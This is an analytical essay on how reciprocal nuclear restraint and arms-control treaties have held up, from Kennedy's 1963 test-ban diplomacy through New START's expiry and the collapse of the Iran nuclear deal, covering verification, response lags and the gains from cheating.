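Khrushchev called Kennedy's speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt. In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) treated the following months as a real-life test of GRIT. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Khrushchev announced that his country had stopped producing strategic bombers. Each side dropped an objection to something the other wanted at the United Nations, and the two countries set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and Kennedy approved the sale of wheat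 to the Soviet Union in October. Etzioni thought the pace had slowed by the time Kennedy was assassinated in November, but concluded that one-sided gestures had reduced tension and led to negotiated agreements.

Sceptics object that relations were improving for other reasons, and they can cite plenty of evidence from Burr and Montford's history. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months before the speech. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already been exchanging secret messages. The United States had proposed a ban that left out underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the main result of the summer was Soviet acceptance of an old offer. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over inspections, including how many to allow each year.

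Kennedy also wanted to keep China from getting the bomb, and Moscow worried about West Germany. W. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States, believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. The Soviet quarrel with Beijing reached a crisis during the same weeks.

The two governments did match each other's steps as Etzioni describes, but that sequence can't establish that the gestures caused the agreement. Both governments already had reasons to settle, and the speech probably only gave them a public signal to act on. Few of the matched steps affected military strength, and even the end of bomber production might have happened anyway, as the Soviet Union turned to missiles.

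The treaty itself moved weapons testing underground. Burr and Montford think it helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on condition that the administration continued testing and improved monitoring.

### The production cuts of 1964

Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, tried the same approach with fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that go into nuclear weapons. In January 1964 he announced a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors. On 20 April he and Khrushchev made parallel announcements. Johnson promised further cuts over four years that, with the earlier ones, would lower enriched uranium production by 40 percent and plutonium production by 20 percent. Khrushchev said he would stop building two new plutonium reactors and substantially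 reduce production of uranium for weapons over the next few years. Britain then said it was winding down its production of military plutonium.

The announcements provided for no inspections, so the United States had no inspectors to confirm what the Soviet Union did. The announcements were also easy to reverse at first, since an operator can restart a reactor it has only shut down. The United States closed its reactors, but the exchange did not lead to a treaty limiting production.

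Johnson said openly that the United States already had the material it needed and should not keep plants running just to provide jobs. The savings alone justified the American cuts. Neither side had much to gain by breaking its word, so the episode is a poor test of whether the threat of retaliation works. It does show that matching announcements can be politically useful, because they let Johnson present a cut he wanted for budgetary reasons as a step towards peace.

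### The moratorium that Washington did not match

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The moratorium was first set to last until the end of that year, but he extended it several times while the United States went on testing.

Monitoring was better than in 1958. In 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) how contacts between Soviet and American scientists helped start and extend the moratorium. The Soviet Union kept its test sites, so it could resume testing without rebuilding anything.

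The Reagan administration still refused. It argued that the Soviet Union had just finished its own series of tests, that a ban would be hard to verify, and that the United States needed tests to develop new weapons and keep existing ones reliable. The Soviet Union said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, almost 19 months after its moratorium began.

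Gorbachev had followed most of Osgood's advice. He announced that he would stop testing, did so, and kept to it for more than a year while the United States continued to test. Washington did not match him because it wanted to go on testing even if Moscow stopped, and it probably preferred tests by both sides to tests by neither. His threat to resume therefore put little pressure on Washington. American officials did raise verification, but the seismometers in Kazakhstan met only one of their objections.

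The restraint may still have had some value as reassurance. Going a year and a half without tests while the other side continues is a greater sacrifice than making a speech, and in Kydd's model that kind of signal is informative. But the effect of the restraint is almost impossible to separate from that of Gorbachev's other concessions.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest informal cuts came as the Soviet Union was falling apart. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised to bring home all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and destroy them. He also promised to remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. Gorbachev responded within eight days with similar promises on artillery shells, mines, missile warheads and naval weapons. Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and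 extended Gorbachev's promises in January 1992.

The announcements provided no way to check any of this. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* puts the number of American tactical weapons overseas in 1991 at nearly 5,000. Estimates of the whole Soviet tactical arsenal ranged from 12,000 to almost 21,700, a spread nearly twice the number of American weapons overseas.

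Some of the promises were much easier to reverse than others, because a government can redeploy warheads it has stored but has to rebuild those it has destroyed. Bush implicitly kept the right to put nuclear weapons back on ships in a crisis. Yeltsin promised to halve the stock of air-delivered tactical weapons, and to put the other half into storage if the United States took matching steps. The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying weapons in 2003.

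Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by the middle of 1992, as they had promised. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service in all. It notes that the pledges were not legally binding or verifiable, so it is hard to establish how far each side complied or how permanent the cuts are.

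The dispute over compliance was mostly about what Russia had not disclosed. According to Arms Control Today, the Russian Defence Ministry claimed to have met the commitments by dismantling the warheads of ground-based tactical missiles and removing tactical weapons from ships and submarines. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly what had happened to its nuclear artillery shells, mines, air-defence warheads and land-based naval air weapons.

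In 2007 a Russian general gave some figures, which can be set beside what Yeltsin had promised.

| Weapons | Cut promised in 1992 | Cut the general reported in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Air-delivered | half | 50 percent |
| Air and missile defence | half | 60 percent |
| Naval | a third | 30 percent (nuclear submarines) |

The figures are close to the promises, but they come from Russia, whose compliance was in question. The State Department's 2017 compliance report didn't repeat the earlier complaints. Russia has since reversed part of the consolidation. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus.

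Bush acted largely because he feared that Moscow might lose control of its warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. The United States also had little use for short-range weapons once the Eastern bloc had collapsed. The American withdrawals were therefore worth making even if Moscow did nothing, though Bush hoped it would follow. In terms of the payoff tables, cheating was worth less than restraint (*t* below *c*), so the United States hardly needed a threat to make it keep its promise.

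That changed for Russia as relations cooled. In 1996 Sergei Kortunov, an official in the Russian president's office, said the military had proposed reversing the 1991 commitments if Russia needed a military answer to NATO's expansion. Russia didn't withdraw from the pledges then, but neither country has agreed to any further limits or exchanges of information on these weapons.

### Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

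The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 and accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Putin then announced that Russia would not deploy ground-launched missiles of the ranges the treaty had covered (500 to 5,500 kilometres) in any region until the United States had deployed such missiles there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer almost immediately, saying that Russia had already deployed banned missiles in breach of its own moratorium (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Washington had told its allies that Russia had four battalions armed with the 9M729.

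In October 2020 Putin proposed that NATO inspect the Russian territory of Kaliningrad for the disputed missile, and that Russia inspect American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland to confirm that they could not fire offensive weapons. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits and transparency, but it withdrew from the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

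Both sides reversed course quickly. The American Typhon launcher is mobile and uses a version of a launching system already on many warships. Russia had been developing intermediate-range missiles all along and used one, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine in November 2024.

The US Army took Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in 2024, and Russia warned that deployments in Europe and Asia would end its moratorium. Typhon units exercised in Australia in July 2025, and Germany said it wanted to buy launchers. On 1 August, Putin announced that serial production of the Oreshnik had begun. On 4 August, the Russian foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium.

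Moscow presented this as the end of a conditional promise whose condition had failed. The argument has some merit, because American launchers had appeared abroad and Russia had warned about them. But the offer applied region by region. American missiles in the Philippines would have released Russia from its promise in Asia but not in Europe, where the deployment to Germany was still only planned. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a deployment. A launcher sent for an exercise may leave within weeks or stay indefinitely, and Putin's formula did not distinguish between the two cases.

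More fundamentally, the two sides never agreed that restraint had begun. If Russia already had four battalions in the field, NATO would have had to accept a Russian advantage under the offer. If Moscow sincerely believed that the 9M729 was within the old limits, it would have seen itself as keeping a promise that its rivals ignored. Inspections in 2020 might have narrowed this dispute over Kaliningrad, but they could not have resolved the separate issue of the American wish for land-based missiles in Asia.

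### The test moratorium since 1996

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, the Soviet Union in 1990 and China in 1996. The United States, Russia and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force because several states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. The major nuclear powers have kept national moratoria on testing, which now depend on one another much as Schelling described. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty.

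In late October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. It was at first unclear what kind of testing he meant, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Within days the energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump told CBS News, in an interview quoted by RFE/RL, that the United States would test "because they test and others test".

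Putin ordered officials to develop options for resuming nuclear tests, and his spokesman said Russia would test if the United States did so first. China said it was keeping its moratorium. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, expects that a test by any of the five recognised nuclear powers would lead others to test.

The accusations became more specific on 6 February 2026, when Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He was giving a speech to mark the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. He said China had muffled the explosion in an underground cavity and had prepared for other tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the charges lies. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff note in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that the American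 officials did not specify the yield of the alleged test.

The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network found two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. It said the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, that these events were far smaller, and that the data alone could not establish their cause. The treaty allows inspections to settle such questions, but only after it enters into force. At these yields, seismic data are therefore weak evidence of either cheating or compliance.

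Attempts to improve detection can arouse suspicion. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to help it detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). Russia had questioned similar experiments in 2023 and 2024. Rusten suggests that the nuclear powers install neutron detectors at one another's sites. The detectors could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

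As of early October 2026, the United States, Russia and China have not openly resumed explosive nuclear testing. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said in February that the United States would return to testing, though not to huge atmospheric explosions. According to SpaceWar, he gave no date and pointed to China and Russia as the standard. Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* reported in September that Moscow still observed its moratorium but had ordered preparations at the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya in case it was needed. On 6 October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits with China. The visits would help with the testing dispute only if they included the test sites.

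The moratorium has survived these accusations partly because the two largest nuclear powers would gain little from renewed testing. American energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the stockpile does not need explosive tests, and Russia also has strong simulation capabilities. China has far fewer past tests to learn from, so Rusten thinks it would gain more than either from a general resumption. If that is right, the United States would damage its position by responding to a small Chinese test with a series of large ones. It would do better to respond without prompting a return to full-scale testing, but its rivals can't tell from the phrase "on an equal basis" how it would respond.

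### Do great powers reciprocate in general?

Individual cases can't show how often a conciliatory act leads to another. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tried to measure this in *Three-Way Street* (1990), a statistical study of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from the late 1940s to the 1980s. They used press reports of events, scored from hostile to cooperative, to build a time series of each country's behaviour towards each of the others. They then estimated how well a country's behaviour could be predicted from its own past behaviour and that of the other two.

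They found that cooperative acts tended to draw cooperative responses, and hostile acts hostile ones. Each government also had a strong tendency to carry on as before, and the behaviour of two powers towards each other could affect the third. A sustained series of gestures therefore has a better chance than an isolated one of changing how a rival behaves, which supports Osgood's advice to keep going after the first step.

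The study is better evidence about diplomacy than about weapons. Press reports cover speeches, visits and protests as well as military decisions, but they don't cover secret programmes. A statistical link between two countries' actions can also come from an event that affects both, as the Cuban missile crisis did before the thaw of 1963.

### Game structure and politics

The table compares how long each commitment lasted with a judgement of whether both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual competition.

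| Commitment | How long it lasted | Did both sides prefer mutual restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Almost three years | At first, but probably not Moscow by mid-1961 |
| Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests | Two months, then a treaty replaced it | Yes, since underground tests could continue |
| Production cuts of 1964 | No agreed end, and no check on Soviet cuts | Washington did, and Moscow's view is less clear |
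| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | Almost 19 months, on one side only | Washington did not |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Most withdrawals have lasted since the early 1990s | Yes when they began |
| Russian missile moratorium | Six years on Moscow's account | Doubtful on both sides |
| Test moratoria since 1996 | 30 years, apart from disputed low-yield tests | Mostly, so far |

Monitoring explains less of this pattern than the theory might suggest. The initiatives of 1991–92 produced the deepest cuts without any verification. The United States could see that Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing but still declined to join him. Verification mattered most in determining which activities governments were willing to limit. Kennedy and Khrushchev could ban atmospheric tests but had to leave out underground ones, which were harder to verify.

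The right-hand column needs some caution, because inferring what a government wanted from what it did would make the explanation circular. Some cases have independent evidence. The Reagan administration said it wanted to keep testing, Johnson said he had enough uranium, and the annual American certifications show that explosive tests have had little technical value for the United States. The evidence for Khrushchev in 1961 is thinner.

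Governments' preferences also changed with domestic politics and the behaviour of third countries, which the two-player model leaves out. A crisis over Berlin and pressure from the Soviet military outweighed the benefits of the first test moratorium. China gave Moscow and Washington a shared reason to sign the test ban treaty in 1963, and Washington now accuses China of secret tests.

The record also makes informal restraint look more reliable than it is, because governments choose where to try it. They offered to give up tests they could do without for a while, reactors that made more material than they needed, and short-range weapons that had become a liability. None offered to stop building its main nuclear missiles simply by announcing it. The cases therefore give fair evidence that rivals can keep promises that require little sacrifice without a treaty, but almost no evidence about promises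 to give up something they believe could decide the contest. The closest case is from 1961, when the Soviet government badly wanted new weapons data and resumed nuclear testing even though it could expect a response within weeks.

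## How have treaties that cap or ban weapons held up?

Governments have signed treaties on some of the things that informal promises left out, such as battleships, long-range missiles and uranium enrichment. A treaty sets out what each side may have, how the others can check and, usually, how much notice a party must give before it leaves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 six months, and New START, signed in 2010, three months. When a government leaves openly, its rivals have at least that long to prepare, a warning they don't get if it violates the treaty in secret.

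No outside power could force the strongest parties to comply, so these treaties were still conditional reciprocal commitments.

### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to cap their fleets of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They also agreed to build no new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit any new ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

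The Japanese navy had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 50 percent stronger than the defender. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's, which was too little to attack, but at 60 percent it would be 67 percent stronger. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60. In return for Japan accepting 60 percent, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

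The treaty provided for no inspectors, but it hardly needed them. A battleship took three or four years to build in a known shipyard, so rivals would have had time to notice a violation and respond in kind.

Foreign observers could count ships but not weigh them, and several Japanese and Italian heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for that type by a tenth or more. The treaty also didn't limit the number of cruisers a navy could have, so the navies competed to build them until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped those as well.

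The London treaty angered many Japanese officers, who thought it made their inferiority permanent. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, and in 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, and the other powers refused. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, which lapsed two years later. Better monitoring could not have changed this, because Japan objected to the ratio itself.

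In March 1936 the remaining powers, the United States, Britain and France, agreed to limit new battleships to 14-inch guns, but to raise the limit to 16 inches if Japan had not joined the agreement by April 1937. Japan did not join, so the limit rose. In June 1938 they also raised the maximum size to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say what it was building. Behind screens that hid the hull, Japan was building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. A determined government could therefore conceal a battleship's size, even though other governments could tell that it was building one.

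### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It has no routine inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union later signed the Biological Weapons Convention and, within about two years, set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that secretly worked on weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

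In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but because anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock, Western scientists argued for years over whether the Soviet explanation could be true. The clearest evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

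Fourteen and a half years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. With the standard payoffs, the threat of a response after that long a lag deters only a government with a horizon of about 21 years or more. Even then, the response was mild. The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow in May 1990, and their governments kept the protest private. They wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on many other issues, and they could not credibly threaten to match the programme because the United States did not want its biological weapons back.

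The lack of inspections also made it hard for the United States to show that it was complying. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991.

Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Daley notes that the technology made the task difficult because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley also blames politics, including disputes over commercial secrets, research on defences against biological attack, and export controls.

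The convention remains in force, and nearly every state belongs to it. Most members have probably complied, perhaps because they never wanted these weapons. The Soviet case shows that the ban could do little about a powerful state that did want them.

### Limits that satellites could check

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and the ABM Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. Both sides were to check the limits with reconnaissance satellites, so each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal what those satellites were meant to count.

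The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States accepted this gap partly because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement didn't limit warheads, so both sides added them, much as the navies had turned to cruisers.

SALT II, signed in June 1979, was meant to close this gap without inspectors. Satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so if a type of missile had been tested with multiple warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying them. The treaty also required bombers with long-range cruise missiles to look different from those without. The US Air Force gave some of its B-52s rounded fairings where the wing meets the body, so that the Soviets could tell them apart by satellite.

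The US Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. President Ronald Reagan had criticised the treaty, but he promised in 1982 not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within the treaty's limits. SALT II worked for several years as an informal conditional commitment, although it never took legal effect. Reagan abandoned the commitment in 1986, citing Soviet violations, and the United States exceeded the limits that November.

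### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The ABM Treaty at first allowed each side two defended areas with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. Both governments relied on being able to retaliate after an attack, and a nationwide defence on the other side might have taken that ability away. Such a defence would have needed very large radars, which took years to build. The treaty restricted where these could go, so in effect each side would have long warning if the other began building a nationwide defence.

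This worked when the Soviet Union cheated. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989, and the radar never went into service. The detection delay may well have been longer than a year, but the breakout time was much longer. An unfinished radar could not protect anything, so the United States could argue about it for six years without losing any military advantage.

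The treaty ended for a different reason. President George W. Bush wanted defences against small attacks from states such as North Korea and Iran, and argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War. He gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia then declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had never entered into force. When Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons in 2018, he presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

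### New START

New START entered into force in February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could check most of the other's launchers by satellite but not the warheads, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons.

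The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that its inspectors did not have equal access to American sites, and called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes. Arms Control Today reported in 2023 that the State Department could no longer certify that Russia was complying. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* explains that the lack of inspections mainly threatened the United States' ability to check the warhead limit.

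Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would not return unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. He later said Russia would still observe the treaty's central limits.

On 1 June 2023, the United States stopped telling Russia the status and location of its missiles and launchers because Russia had stopped providing the same information, according to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia's violation of New START* (2023). It also revoked inspectors' visas. Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* describes these countermeasures as reversible. The United States kept to the treaty's central limits and continued to announce missile launches under a separate agreement.

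This is close to the proportionate response that repeated-game theory recommends. It kept a dispute over transparency from becoming a race to deploy warheads, but it didn't bring Russia back. Moscow had made its return depend on the war in Ukraine, which evidently mattered more to it than losing American data.

The limits roughly held anyway. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes an American assessment, made "with high confidence", that Russia carried out no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. But the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* warned that without inspections and notifications, each side would become less sure over time that the other was observing the warhead limit.

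### After New START

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* quotes the offer. Trump at first called it a good idea but never formally answered, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. On the day the treaty expired, he said he wanted experts to work on a new one instead.

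Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep its moratorium "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits". Schelling had used nearly the same formula in 1960. Lavrov thought Washington was in no hurry to exceed the limits. Russia can still use satellites to check whether the United States stays within the limits on launchers, but neither side can now inspect the other's missiles to count warheads.

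The American objection was largely about China. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that true arms control must now include China because its arsenal is growing so fast. According to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START deployment* (2026), critics of New START thought it kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter both Russia and China. Beijing refuses to join until the two larger powers make deep cuts.

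Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, drew the opposite conclusion. Liang reports that she warned senators that if the United States ignored the offer and began adding warheads, Russia could add its own faster. If she is right, keeping the limits for a while would have served American interests even with China outside them. The administration evidently preferred to keep its options open. One of its officials pointed out that the United States could deploy weapons it holds in reserve if the president ordered it.

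In August Kommersant quoted a source who said there was no dialogue between the two countries and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* (Kang) reports that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits.

### The Iran nuclear deal

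In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran would run only about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent. A bomb normally needs about 90 percent.

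Officials judged the deal by Iran's "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that the deal raised this from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time in this sense is shorter than *B*, because Iran would still have had to build a working weapon after that.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the declared plants closely. If they suspected another site, Iran could delay them for up to 24 days. A complaint could then take 35 days in the deal's own dispute procedure and another 30 at the Security Council. These 89 days of delay would have left about nine months of the year. The sanctions could not physically stop Iran from making a bomb in that time, but they were a penalty Iran could foresee, and other governments would have had time to consider a military response.

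The 30-day step is known as snapback. Normally, any permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under the resolution that endorsed the deal, a party could report "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions' return.

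The two sides could reverse their concessions at very different speeds. The United States had mostly suspended sanctions, which a president could bring back within months. Before receiving any relief, Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, removed thousands of centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete.

### How the deal came apart

On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, and by November it had fully restored its sanctions under its own power, without using the UN clause. The day after the announcement, IAEA head Yukiya Amano confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments.

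The United States objected mainly that the deal was bad even if Iran kept it. Trump argued that its main limits would run out after 10 to 15 years and leave Iran close to a bomb. The deal also didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. American officials added that Iranian documents Israel had seized showed that Iran had lied about its earlier work on weapons.

Iran argued that it had kept its side of the deal and received sanctions in return. It waited a year while the European parties tried to preserve some of the promised trade, then began to exceed the limits in steps. It said the deal entitled it to do so once sanctions returned, and promised to reverse the steps if it got the sanctions relief it was owed.

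| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the limits on the size of its uranium stock and on enrichment |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at an underground plant, Fordow |
| January 2020 | Drops the limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent |
| February 2021 | Ends the additional inspections |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent |

These steps resemble Osgood's GRIT in reverse. Iran announced small escalations in advance to try to draw the other side back to the bargain. Instead, the Trump administration added sanctions, and talks under President Joe Biden did not restore the deal. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days.

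The United States tried to use the UN clause in August 2020, but most members of the Security Council thought a state that had left the deal no longer had the right to do so. In July 2025, Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, cooperated with inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the three countries thought Iran did not engage seriously, while Iran's foreign minister claimed he had made workable proposals. They invoked the clause on 28 August. They later cited an IAEA report of 4 September which, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*, put Iran's enriched uranium at 48 times the amount the deal allowed.

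The Council voted on 19 September, and only four members supported keeping the sanctions lifted. The three European governments consider them restored since 27 September. Russia and China, both permanent members, could not veto the clause, but they rejected the result. They and Iran replied that the Europeans had no right to use it. Moscow and Beijing argued that the Europeans had broken their own obligations under the deal (Security Council Report, 2025). In their view, all UN sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) sets out this dispute in detail.

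The two sides' accounts are partly about different years. In 2018 Iran was keeping the nuclear limits and the United States broke its promise on sanctions. In 2025 Iran was far outside the limits, and the Europeans had good factual grounds for a complaint, whether or not their legal argument was sound. The American withdrawal therefore better shows how a party can use quick reversal against an agreement that inspectors say is being kept. But the Obama administration could hardly have defended the deal to Congress if sanctions had been slow to restore.

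Monitoring has become much worse since the deal collapsed. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the key facilities since the first attacks (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but not let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

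### What kept the limits in place

The entries on response lags and gains below are rough judgements, since no government published its own estimates in these terms.

| Agreement | Monitoring | Response lag | Gain from cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Ships visible in shipyards | Years, but the violator needed years too | Slow to arrive | Lasted almost 15 years, until Japan left |
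| Biological Weapons Convention | No routine inspections | More than 14 years | Large in Soviet eyes | Still in force, but Moscow violated it from the start |
| SALT limits | Satellites | Months to years | Small beside existing arsenals | Held broadly for 14 years, until the United States left |
| ABM Treaty | Satellites | Shorter than the time needed to build a defence | Large but slow | Lasted 30 years, until the United States left |
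| New START | Satellites, and inspections until 2020 | Probably months for added warheads | Small beside existing arsenals | Expired after 15 years |
| Iran deal | Close inspection | About three months for UN sanctions | Large, because Iran had no bomb | The United States left less than three years after signing |

Caps on ships, launchers and radars held for some time, but the Soviet Union never complied with the ban on biological weapons. Monitoring and a low gain from cheating could both help explain why the caps held. Both sides already had most of the capped weapons in large numbers, so a few extra would not have been decisive. The two conditions usually occurred together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The ABM Treaty is the most useful exception, because it held for three decades even though a working defence might have been decisive. The slow pace of building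 such a defence seems to have mattered at least as much as good satellites.

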